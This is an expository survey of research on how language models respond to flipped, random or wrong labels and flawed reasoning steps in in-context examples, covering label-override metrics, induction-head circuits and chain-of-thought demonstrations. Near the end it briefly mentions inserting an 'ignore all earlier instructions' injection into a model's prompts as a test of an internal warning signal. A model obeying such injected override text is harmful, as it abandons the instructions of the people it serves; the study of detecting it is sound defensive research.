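*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, subtitled "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels", seems at first to confirm that small models cannot flip labels. It tests eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight classification tasks with 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero over thousands of predictions.

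This rate is zero by definition. It counts an answer only if, with flipped examples in the prompt, the answer equals both the true label and the flipped label. A review whose true label is POS has the flipped label NEG, and tasks with three labels replace each label with the next in a cycle, so the true and flipped labels always differ. A model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score zero, and so would a model that ignored the examples, so the zero is no evidence about what any model did.

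The accuracies in the same study do contain evidence. The table gives the results, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples on six of the tasks. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the previous two.

| Task | Number of labels | Right, with correct examples | Right, with flipped examples | Matches the flipped label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 |
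| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 0 |
| Duplicate questions | 2 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 3 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| The same task, other data (SNLI) | 3 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| News topics | 4 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

On short film reviews, the model's score with flipped examples was close to 50%, between the roughly 90.4% expected if it had ignored them (its score with no examples) and the roughly 8% expected if it had followed them. The formula gives 53% as the share of reversed answers, but a score this close to 50% could equally come from guessing. The score fell further with more examples, by 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight.

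On the news task, which has four labels, 35% of the model's answers after flipped examples were neither the true topic nor the flipped one, whereas with correct examples only 14% were wrong at all. A model switching between the ordinary rule and the flipped one should give only those two labels. The prompt had only eight examples, about two per topic, so the model may have guessed at some other relabelling or favoured whichever topic appeared most often. It may also have become worse at the task, as competence imitation would predict, but general confusion would produce the same result.

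Each prompt in this study began with an instruction, such as one to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG, whereas Jerry Wei and colleagues' prompts contained only examples. If the model uses examples to infer the task, the instruction should have limited the damage from flipped labels, yet accuracy on film reviews still halved. The instruction doesn't fully specify the task, though, because a user could ask for "POS or NEG" and still be using the words in reverse. On duplicate questions, flipped examples helped. The model scored 40.6% with no examples and 71.6% with eight flipped ones, presumably because the examples gave it information about the format and labels that it had lacked.

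### From eight examples to hundreds

Eight examples may be too few. Kossen and colleagues tested every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt, on open models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This took little extra computation, because a language model gives a probability for every token in its input, not only for the next one. If the prompt holds 100 labelled reviews, the probability the model gives the first label is a prediction with no examples, the probability it gives the second is a prediction after one, and so on.

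Kossen and colleagues scored answers against the flipped rule, and their models beat chance on it. They therefore reject the claim that small models do not change their answers when labels are flipped. Their results may differ from those of Jerry Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiment because the smallest models in that experiment had a few hundred million parameters and saw 32 examples, while Kossen and colleagues' smallest had 7 billion and saw as many as would fit in the prompt. Even the two small state-space models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* learned flipped labels, so there is no fixed size below which models cannot do so. Training data, the task and the number of examples all seem to affect how large a model must be.

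Kossen and colleagues found that models were less confident when they followed flipped labels than when they followed ordinary ones. They measured this with entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. With two labels and natural logarithms, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33. Entropy stayed higher with flipped labels, and the curves levelled off before the gap closed. The researchers concluded that examples cannot remove the lasting effect of what a model learned in training.

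The gap did not shrink consistently in larger models. On film reviews it was 0.52 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 0.48 with 13 billion and 0.17 with 70 billion. On news topics, where flipping replaced each label with the next one instead of swapping two, it grew from 0.75 to 0.95 to 1.00 across the same three sizes. Instruction tuning also had mixed effects. For Falcon-40B it widened the gap on film reviews from 0.39 to 0.48 and on hate speech from 0.19 to 0.31, but narrowed it on subjective sentences from 0.23 to 0.16.

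The researchers also tried telling the models about the flip. One prompt explained that "negative means positive and positive means negative", another told the model to ignore all prior knowledge, and a third told it to flip the meaning of every answer. The first and third helped when there were few examples. With many examples, none of the three helped, and performance again levelled off below its level with ordinary labels. The prompts had surprisingly little effect on the largest Llama 2 model. If the models had only been unsure which rule the user meant, an explicit statement should have closed the gap. It seems that a model can identify the right task and still be influenced by the ordinary meaning of the label words.

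The order of the examples also matters. When Kossen and colleagues showed models flipped labels followed by an equal number of ordinary ones, the answers leaned towards the ordinary rule. In the opposite order, they leaned towards the flipped rule. An ideal learner that weighed all the evidence equally would answer the same way in both cases, but these models gave more weight to the labels nearest the question. Correcting the last few examples in a flawed prompt may therefore help more than the overall share of correct labels would suggest.

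Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how the examples add up. It treats the model as weighing two rules, here the flipped one and the ordinary one. After N flipped examples,

log odds of the flipped rule = b + γ · N^(1 − α)

The number b is the log odds before any examples, so a strong prior makes it very negative. γ sets how much the examples count, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less than the one before. For an ideal Bayesian learner with labels of constant reliability, α would be 0 and every example would add the same amount. The odds are even when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

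N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

With the invented values γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a prior of b = −3 needs 9 examples to reach even odds and a prior of b = −6 needs 36, so doubling the strength of the prior quadruples the number of examples needed. On this account, the model's answers change little at first, then switch quickly around this number (N*). This could explain why a model appears unable to flip its answers in one experiment but flips them in another with more examples.

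Bigelow and colleagues mostly tested personas. They showed the model a series of yes-or-no answers from, say, a callous character, and tested when it started to answer the same way. They also tested flipped sentiment labels on financial news, with three labels instead of two. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stayed near 50% on film reviews with eight flipped examples. It needed substantially more examples to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt the personas. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out cases. Those cases also varied a vector that the researchers added to the model's internal activations to push it towards one rule or the other.

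The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 adopted the personas after only a few examples, much faster than the smaller models. This fits the idea that larger models follow their prompts more readily, though the experiment tested personas, not label words.

Under this formula, a model given enough examples would eventually adopt the flipped rule completely, whereas Kossen and colleagues found a plateau. A slow rise and a plateau may be hard to tell apart in practice. If each example has less effect than the one before, the curve becomes nearly flat long before it stops rising, and the models of 2023 could not take in enough text to show whether it would keep rising.

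The financial-news test comes from 2024 work by Agarwal and colleagues on prompts with hundreds of examples. *Semantic Anchors* later cited this work as evidence that smaller models still struggle to override label meanings after hundreds of examples, while Liu cited it as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases. Both could be right if larger models succeed where smaller ones struggle. On either reading, a handful of examples is a poor test of what a long prompt can do, and current models accept far longer prompts than models did in 2023.

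### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

The evidence on 2026 models is indirect. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on pictures that contradict common knowledge. Without examples, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-31B gave many of the correct counts a probability near zero, because these contradicted their training. With 16 examples, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply, to nearly 1 for questions about colour, while on ordinary pictures it hardly changed.

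Both models therefore overcame a strong prior after only 16 examples. But the examples asked them to report what was in the picture, so the correct answer was always visible and the words kept their usual meanings. Flipped labels require a model to use a word to mean its opposite, which is probably harder. A correct answer about a surprising picture also helps the user however the prompt is read, whereas following a flipped label is right only if the user flipped it on purpose.

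Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, may help the model to flip its labels, because it could state the reversed rule and then apply it. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model did flip its labels when it reasoned this way on tasks with a fixed set of answers, contrary to the earlier claim that smaller models cannot. This suggests that some of the failures in earlier experiments came from making the model answer in a single word. A search of research papers found no flipped-label test of the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. Kossen and colleagues suspected in 2023 that a more capable model, told about the flip, might reverse its answers without any examples.

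## Why larger models follow wrong labels, and how wrong answers are copied inside the network

In most experiments with flipped labels, larger models followed the demonstrations more closely than smaller ones. One possible reason is that only large models can learn a new label mapping. Another is that large models respond to more of the prompt, including its mistakes. Researchers have tested both ideas, and some have also looked inside networks to find which parts produce the wrong answer.

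### Recognition stays flat while learning grows

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately on 16 classification datasets, using prompts with 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. They tested three families of base models, all now outdated: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and Meta's LLaMA (7 billion to 65 billion).

Pan and colleagues isolated recognition by using random labels, so a model could beat chance only by recognising the task and answering from its prior. They isolated learning by using abstract labels (digits, letters or symbols) and removing every description of the task, so a model could beat chance only by using the example pairs.

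With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples, and the smallest OPT model by about 5. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they saw, while large ones improved steeply as examples were added. With 16 examples, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 scored as well with abstract labels as with correct, ordinary ones. LLaMA-65B also improved but did not reach its score with correct, ordinary labels. The gains were larger on sentiment than on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

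These results help explain why random labels lower scores more in larger models. Correct labels raised the large models' scores above what recognition alone gave them, so those scores had further to fall when the labels became random. A small model with eight examples scored about the same with correct and random labels.

The flat curve is weaker evidence about recognition than it looks, though. Random labels follow no rule on average, but those in a single prompt can suggest one by chance. With eight demonstrations and two possible labels, six or more of the labels will be wrong in about one prompt in seven, and a model that is good at learning from pairs may then lean towards the reversed rule. Tests with random labels alone can't rule out that larger models get better at recognition but also lose more accuracy to misleading pairs, so that the two effects cancel out.

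Pan and colleagues also point out that what they call learning may itself be an advanced kind of recognition. A model might match the examples to a concept from its training, such as sorting texts by sentiment, and then need to learn only which label stands for which category. With two labels, it would only have to choose between two possible pairings.

### Do the two abilities compete during training?

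If recognition and learning were separate skills, a model might gain one at the expense of the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for such trade-offs in base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model, they measured accuracy with random labels and with abstract labels on the finished version and on 16 checkpoints, which are copies the developers saved at intervals during training.

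Wang and colleagues counted an interval between checkpoints as competition if one accuracy rose while the other fell, each by more than one point. They measured the intensity of competition as the loss in one ability divided by the gain in the other. If learning improves by 4 points while recognition drops by 3, the intensity is 0.75. Every model they checked showed some competition. Models with a higher average intensity tended to have lower final accuracy with correct labels, with a correlation of −0.59. In the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but share the same training set-up, competition began earlier in larger models but was generally milder. They suggest that a larger network has room to give each ability its own neurons.

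"Competition" may be too strong a word for some of these results. Two accuracies that fluctuated independently would move in opposite directions about half the time, so the 37.5% rate that Wang and colleagues report for both Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B could arise without any trade-off. The rate for Pythia-6.9B also varied with the number of checkpoints, from 12.5% with 8 to 53% with 32. The correlation comes from only about ten models, which differ in training data as well as in intensity scores.

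A further experiment gives better evidence that one model may not combine the two abilities well. Wang and colleagues took the Pythia-1B checkpoint that was best at recognition and the one that was best at learning, and added their predictions, with weights based on each checkpoint's accuracy. The pair averaged 56.3% over the 16 datasets, compared with 44.6% for the finished Pythia-1B with correct labels and 51.7% for Pythia-12B, which has six times as many parameters as the pair. If the balance between the abilities depends on training as well as size, models of the same size should respond differently to wrong labels. In Liu's animal task, random labels did hurt Pythia-1B far more than Llama-3.2-1B.

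### A theory of why larger models take in more noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, studied models simple enough that they could calculate the best possible version of each size, then worked out mathematically how label errors would affect it.

In their simpler setting, each input x is a list of numbers, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them. The weights differ from task to task, so the model has to infer them from M demonstrations. Each demonstration's answer y also contains a random error with variance σ². The model is a single attention head, the component that a transformer (the design behind most language models) uses to draw information from earlier text. It predicts the answer to a new input x with

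prediction = (1/M) · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢᵀ U x)

which adds up the demonstrated answers, giving more weight to demonstrations whose inputs resemble the new one. The matrix U determines which features of the inputs count towards the resemblance. Its rank r is the number of independent features it can compare, and Shi and colleagues use r to represent model size.

They proved that the best model of rank r keeps the r features that vary most and ignores the rest. As an analogy, they compare the high-variance features to telling words like "positive" and the low-variance ones to filler like "even" and "just". Let a be the part of the answer's variance that the model's r features account for, and b the part it misses. After training on long prompts, the expected squared error is approximately

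error ≈ b + (1/M) · [(r + 1) · a + r · b + r · σ²]

The first term falls as the model grows, because a larger model misses less. The bracketed term is the error from estimating the weights from only M demonstrations, and it grows with each extra feature. Label errors contribute through r · σ², so they increase the error more in a larger model.

A toy calculation shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose there are 32 demonstrations and the answers have a variance of 1. A small model compares 4 features that account for 0.7 of this variance, and a large model compares 12 features that account for all of it.

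| | No label errors (σ² = 0) | Large label errors (σ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 4 features | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Large model, 12 features | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The large model is slightly better with clean labels and much worse with noisy ones. With different numbers, it might never be better. If the 4 features already accounted for everything, the extra 8 would only add error, and Shi and colleagues prove a separate theorem for that case.

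Their other setting replaces the weighted sum with a harder rule, in which the label depends on whether two hidden yes-or-no features agree. Size is now the number of attention heads. The best small model consists of some of the heads of the best large one, and these cover the important features. With 2 important features out of 8, a small model with 4 heads and a large one with 8, irrelevant features contribute half as much noise to the small model's output as to the large one's, measured by the noise's expected squared size.

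Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 demonstrations and flipping a growing share of the labels. The larger models lost more accuracy, in both base and chat versions. In another test, they added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and measured attention in the final layer. In Llama 2 13B, attention linked the label mainly to the review, while in the 70B version it linked the label to both sentences. This matches the theory, but the test covered only two models and 100 prompts, and a model can attend to text that hardly affects its answer.

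The theory assumes random errors, so it can explain why scattered mistakes hurt larger models more. It does not fully explain the flipped-label results, in which a large model adopts a fully reversed rule while a small one stays near chance. In the regression setting, reversing the sign of every answer reverses the weights, and the reversed weights are as common in training as the originals. The toy model therefore has no prior against the reversed rule, and a small model would follow it as readily as a large one.

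The theory also describes the best possible model of each size, which real training may not reach, and it leaves out the layers and training data that real models gain as they grow. Shi and colleagues note that the gap between small and large models appears only if both the pre-training data and the prompt contain noise. In the theory, the large model does worse because it averages over more features, so bad examples can make its output less accurate even though it neither misunderstands the task nor imitates a careless author's level of skill.

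### Where correct and incorrect prompts part ways

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examines the inner workings of real models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at each token separately. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its results to that list. After the last layer, the network converts the list for the last token in the text into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

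The "logit lens", a method from a 2020 blog post, applies that final conversion early. If h is the list at the last position after layer ℓ, and W is the matrix the network normally uses at the very end, the early scores are

scores at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h at layer ℓ)

where LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. No extra training is needed, which matters because a newly trained decoder might find the right answer in numbers that the network itself never uses for its output.

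Halawi and colleagues applied the method to eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters. The models, all now outdated, included GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 7B. The tests covered 14 text classification datasets and a toy task of sorting objects into plants, sports and animals. In the prompts with wrong labels, every class consistently got another class's label. The researchers reported calibrated accuracy.

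With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower when every label was wrong than when every label was correct. On datasets with more than two labels, it chose the label given by the false mapping twice as often with 40 demonstrations as with none, so it was at least partly following the mapping and not just making random errors.

The logit lens results were nearly the same for correct and incorrect prompts in the early layers and then separated sharply. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the critical layer was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32, it was between layers 13 and 17. After the critical layer, accuracy kept improving with correct demonstrations and fell with incorrect ones.

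Removing the layers after 16 therefore raised GPT-J's accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The researchers call the drop in accuracy over these late layers "overthinking". When they switched off only the attention heads in those layers, accuracy with wrong labels was 47.6%, almost the same as when they removed the layers entirely. Switching off only the MLPs gave 38.0%, so the late attention heads seem to cause most of the drop.

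The size of the effect varies with the model and the wording of the prompt. For GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers changed accuracy with wrong labels from 45.2% to 46.1%, within the margin of error. For GPT2-XL, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.6%. Llama 2 7B did better on all 14 datasets when stopped after layer 19, and the instruction-tuned models also overthought. On short film reviews, GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell with 10 of 15 prompt formats.

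The middle layers apparently relied on the ordinary meaning of the label words, which is a narrower finding than "the truth" in the paper's title implies. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and gave incorrect demonstrations, stopping early no longer beat chance on film reviews. In Pan and colleagues' terms, task recognition is visible by the middle of the network, and much of the task learning happens later. On this reading, an early answer comes from the prior and is correct only when the user wants the ordinary labels.

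### How a head copies a false answer

To explain the late heads, Halawi and colleagues built on earlier research into induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next. The following prompt has four examples in the style of their toy task, all with wrong labels:

```
onions: sport
hockey: animal
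horse: plant
garlic: sport
beet:
```

Suppose first that the last line were "onions:" again. An ordinary induction head would then work in three steps.

1. At the word "sport" in the first line, another head, called a previous-token head, copies information from just before it. That position now holds "sport" together with a record that it came after "onions". (The colon in between is no obstacle, since attention can already have moved information about "onions" onto it.)
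2. At the end of the prompt, the induction head compares the current item with these records. The best match is the first "sport", so the head puts most of its attention there.
3. The head copies "sport" into the running list at the last position, which raises the score of "sport" as the next word.

The prompt ends with "beet", which has not appeared before, so an exact match fails. By the later layers, however, the network also represents that a beet is a vegetable. A head that matches by category will attend to the labels after "onions" and "garlic", both "sport", and make that answer more likely. Halawi and colleagues use the term "false induction head" for a head that attends to labels, especially those of items in the same class as the new one, and makes those labels more likely.

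They scored each head on the first two properties. The score is the head's attention to the labels of same-class items, minus its attention to the other labels divided by the number of wrong classes. If a head gives 0.4 and 0.3 of its attention to the labels after "onions" and "garlic", and 0.1 to each of the other two, its score is 0.7 − 0.2/2 = 0.6. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

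To test whether these heads cause the wrong answers, the researchers removed the five highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads by setting their outputs to zero. They chose the five using only the toy task, then tested the model on the 14 real datasets. The gap between correct and incorrect prompts shrank by 38.9% on average, with only a small loss of accuracy after correct demonstrations. Removing five random heads made little difference. The five chosen heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average difference of −0.04 for random sets of five.

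Removing the heads left about 60% of the gap. When only half the labels were wrong, removing them closed 15% of it. Halawi and colleagues tested this only on GPT-J, where overthinking was especially strong. They also note that setting a head to zero can disrupt the rest of the network, because later layers never received such input in training, so the true contribution of these heads could be larger or smaller.

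Copying offers a simple explanation for a result that might otherwise suggest that the model imitates the labeller's competence. GPT-J's accuracy fell smoothly as the share of wrong labels in the prompt rose. It lost 12 points when half the labels were wrong, a little under half of what it lost when all were wrong. A head that copies labels from similar items would produce the same curve, because more of its attention falls on wrong labels as their share rises. The model would not need to estimate how careful the labeller was.

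### When one plus one makes three

Copying labels cannot explain every response to wrong examples, because some require an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts like this one:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

Ordinary arithmetic gives 6, and the pattern gives 7. Ye and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on numbers up to 999. They kept the correct answer to the test question out of the examples, so a model could not succeed by copying it. All six learned to add one to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

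To find out how, the researchers used path patching on Gemma-2 9B. They ran the model on two prompts, one with ordinary sums and the other with 1 added to each answer, and recorded the internal activity for each. Then they replaced selected parts of the activity in the off-by-one run with the matching parts from the ordinary run. If a replacement moves the answer from 7 back towards 6, that part helps add the 1.

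They found three groups of attention heads, which they believe work together as follows. At the equals sign after "1+1", the early layers have already prepared the answer 2, but the next token is 3. Previous-token heads at the "3" bring forward information from the equals sign, recording the discrepancy. At the last equals sign, what the researchers call function induction heads attend to the answers in the examples, retrieve the discrepancy and write "+1" into the running list. Consolidation heads in the last two layers then combine this with the ordinary sum to produce 7. The structure is the same as in an induction head, but the network carries forward an operation instead of a word.

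Nine heads together approximated "add one", and no single head did the whole addition. When Ye and colleagues added the heads' output to a simple prompt that only repeats a digit, one head made the next digit more likely, another made the original digit less likely, and a third made all larger digits more likely.

Six of these heads were essential. With 16 examples, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the output of the six heads with their output from the ordinary-addition run, off-by-one accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. This test avoids one weakness of the GPT-J experiment because the replacement values come from a real run of the model instead of being zeros.

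Off-by-one addition is better evidence than copied labels that models infer the task from the examples. The model can still add correctly, but it infers what the examples have in common and applies it to new numbers. If it were imitating a careless author, its errors would vary, because a careless author's sums would be wrong by varying amounts. But the result would look the same if a user had unknowingly made the same mistake in every example, which is a real possibility when the examples are code.

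Ye and colleagues found the same three groups in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, though the consolidation heads were weaker in Mistral. They acknowledge that their circuit is incomplete by the standard tests and that their tasks are artificial.

### Why deleting the heads is a poor remedy

Removing the heads that reproduce wrong examples could also make a model worse at tasks where it should follow the examples. Ye and colleagues did not set out to test removal as a fix, but they switched off the same six heads in Gemma-2 on four related tasks: adding two instead of one, answering multiple-choice questions with every answer moved on by one letter, encoding letters with a Caesar cipher (replacing each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet), and adding numbers in base 8. Accuracy fell substantially on all four, and the model went back towards the ordinary version of each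 task. It kept some accuracy on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other heads must contribute there.

Base-8 addition and ciphers are legitimate tasks, and someone who demonstrates them wants the model to follow the examples. In base 8, 25 + 16 = 43, which looks wrong to a reader who expects 41. A model without these heads would "correct" it to 41. Even the intact model handled base 8 badly. When the ordinary sum needed adjusting, it made the right adjustment in only about 15% of cases, and it sometimes adjusted sums that were already correct. It seems to have learned a rough "add two" rule instead of the real one, but removing the heads stopped it from adjusting sums at all.

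The five GPT-J heads are probably useful too, because a head that copies labels from similar items also copies correct ones. Removing them reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct, but Halawi and colleagues measured this on familiar tasks with ordinary label words, where the model could rely on its prior knowledge. Removing them might do much more harm when the examples are the only source of the answer, as when a company sorts customer messages into "foo" and "bar" or into categories of its own.

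The two studies examined different models and tasks, so the heads they found may not be the same. In Llama-2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, well after the critical layers that Halawi and colleagues found in that model. This is consistent with the late layers adjusting an ordinary answer to match the prompt, but it does not show that the same heads do both jobs.

A less drastic option would be to use the internal signals as a warning. If the answer in the middle layers differs from the final one, the examples may be pulling the model away from its prior. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they put an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions into GPT-NeoX's prompts, and stopping at layer 20 worked better than running the whole model. The warning would also go off for a genuine base-8 exercise, so a developer could use it to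 decide when to ask the user what they meant, but could not safely use it to overrule the examples.

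## Wrong reasoning in worked solutions

A wrong label is one wrong word, but a worked solution can go wrong in several places. Chain-of-thought prompts often include demonstrations that each show a rationale, meaning the steps that lead to the answer. The model can then build on the steps it writes for the new question, which helps with problems that take several operations. Here is one demonstration question with three possible rationales:

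```
Question: A shop has 7 lamps. Two deliveries bring 4 lamps each.
          How many lamps does it have now?

Correct:        The shop starts with 7 lamps. Two deliveries of 4
                bring 8 more. 7 + 8 = 15.

Wrong equation: The shop starts with 7 lamps. Two deliveries of 4
                bring 8 more. 7 + 8 = 13.

Other problem:  A train has 240 seats in 8 carriages, so each has
                240 / 8 = 30. Five carriages have 5 * 30 = 150.
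```

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, compared prompts of these kinds, mainly on the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They used GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and averaged three runs:

| Steps shown in the examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None, only the answers | 10.1% |
| Correct | 27.4% |
| Correct wording, wrong equation | 24.4% |
| Correct wording, no equation | 21.5% |
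| Equation only | 10.0% |
| Taken from another problem | 3.0% |

The wrong equation lowered the score by 3 points, less than leaving the equation out did. Even a false sum shows the model where a sum belongs, and the model can do the adding itself. The rationales from other problems were correct for those problems, but PaLM solved fewer problems with them than with no steps at all. It tended to write statements unrelated to the question.

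False steps also greatly reduced accuracy on another of the paper's tasks, judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. The correct steps name the athlete's sport and the sport the action belongs to, then compare the two. When the examples gave the wrong sport, such as calling the basketball player Jamal Murray a soccer player, accuracy fell from about 94% to about half (the figures in the paper's tables range from 46% to 54%). When the examples had no steps, accuracy was 71%. Codex's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 53.5% with the false steps.

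Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh printed ten of PaLM's outputs from cases where the correct and false examples led to different answers. They marked eight as containing at least one wrong sport, for instance calling hockey players basketball players. Competence imitation predicts this, but a model that took the task to be "name a wrong sport" would do the same. The sports task may differ from arithmetic because its steps consist entirely of recalled facts, so false examples make the whole rationale wrong, whereas a wrong equation leaves most of the solution intact.

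### Invalid steps, sound answers

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) kept the facts from each question and the arithmetic correct, but wrote steps that did not logically lead to the answer. For the lamp question, such a rationale might be: "The shop starts with 7 lamps and gets two deliveries of 4. 7 − 4 = 3. Since 3 * 6 = 18, it now has 18 − 3 = 15 lamps."

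They put eight demonstrations in each prompt and tested on 800 GSM8K problems. The scores, in per cent, are for four models that are all outdated now:

| Model | No steps | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Steps unrelated to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (base model) | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 16.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 16.2 |
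| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues say that examples with invalid reasoning steps keep over 80 to 90% of the performance of examples with valid steps, under various metrics. For text-davinci-002, the scores are 39.5 with invalid steps and 48.5 with valid ones, a ratio of 81%. But the model already scores 15.4 with no steps, so invalid steps kept about 73% of the gain from valid steps.

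The model reasoned in much the same way after invalid examples as after valid ones. Its steps were nearly always sound when it reached the right answer, and it made the same types of error when it failed. In 196 of the 800 problems, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer, and in 62 of those it was the prompt with invalid steps. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, the score fell only from 45.2 to 39.4, even though two of the four invalid demonstrations also ended in a wrong answer.

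A model that matched the quality of its demonstrations should have produced nonsense that occasionally arrived at the right number. The models tested did not, which is evidence against competence imitation, at least for models of 2022. text-davinci-002 reversed most of its answers when every label was flipped, but it did not copy invalid logic. This difference fits task inference, because flipped labels follow a rule that the model can apply to a new input, whereas each invalid rationale goes wrong in its own way.

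A less flattering explanation is that the model takes little from the steps beyond their general form. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that the models already knew how to reason about such problems and that the demonstrations mainly showed what the output should look like. They also point out that the models would have failed if the user had wanted invalid reasoning. The case is clearest for Flan-PaLM, whose developers had trained it on arithmetic with written-out steps. Its score did not change even when the steps were unrelated. Models in the same family kept to the ordinary meaning of "positive" after 32 flipped labels, so Flan-PaLM may have scored the same here because it disregarded the examples. Good reasoning after bad examples therefore shows that the model did not copy the bad reasoning, but not that it worked out what the user wanted. Min and colleagues' finding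 that random labels did little harm is ambiguous in the same way.

The other three models did respond to some features of the demonstrations. When the demonstrated steps were about a different problem, text-davinci-002 wrote unrelated steps in 15 of 20 inspected outputs, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs, or passengers and buses. All the demonstrations shared the simple pattern of ignoring the question, which the model could follow without judging whether any argument was valid. In this condition, the demonstrations' final answers were also wrong for the questions asked, so the unrelated steps may not be the only cause.

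### Correct examples that lower accuracy

The model text-davinci-002 scored nine points lower when its prompt examples contained invalid steps, but the invalidity may not fully explain the drop. One of the altered prompt's eight final answers was also wrong, and its text was stranger than anything in an ordinary textbook. The May 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues shows how much an unusual example can affect a model even when nothing in it is wrong.

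They separate an example's correctness from its utility. An example is correct if its answer is right for its own input. Its utility depends on the whole prompt and on the questions that follow:

utility of example i = error rate without example i − error rate with it

Correct examples can make a model less accurate. On film reviews, correctly labelled but edited examples lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 96.4% to 56.9%, a larger drop than the one described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B.

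To test reasoning, Qiu and colleagues used ProverQA, a set of logic problems graded by the number of steps required. They added distracting facts to the eight prompt examples and shuffled the premises, but kept the original, still-correct reasoning and answers. With all eight examples altered, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 72.9% to 68.1% on medium problems and from 57.8% to 51.9% on hard ones, below the 53.0% it reached on hard problems with no examples. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 1.2 points on medium problems but 5.3 on hard ones.

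Accuracy generally fell more for smaller models and on harder problems, with some exceptions. Gemma-4-4B lost 4.3 points on medium problems and almost nothing on hard ones. In another test, the researchers put irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles, into arithmetic examples. Both the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models lost accuracy on simple problems, but only the smallest model clearly did on complex ones. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models lost at most 1.3 points on medium and hard problems when given the altered logic examples. On the hard problems, Gemma-4-31B did better with no examples (87.3%) than with eight unaltered ones (85.9%), so the examples weren't helping it anyway.

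The position of the altered examples also mattered, but the effect differed between models. When 24 of 32 film-review examples were altered, Llama-2-7B did worse with the altered ones at the end of the prompt (77.6%) than at the start (81.1%). Llama-3.1-8B did much worse with them at the start (83.4%) than at the end (97.1%).

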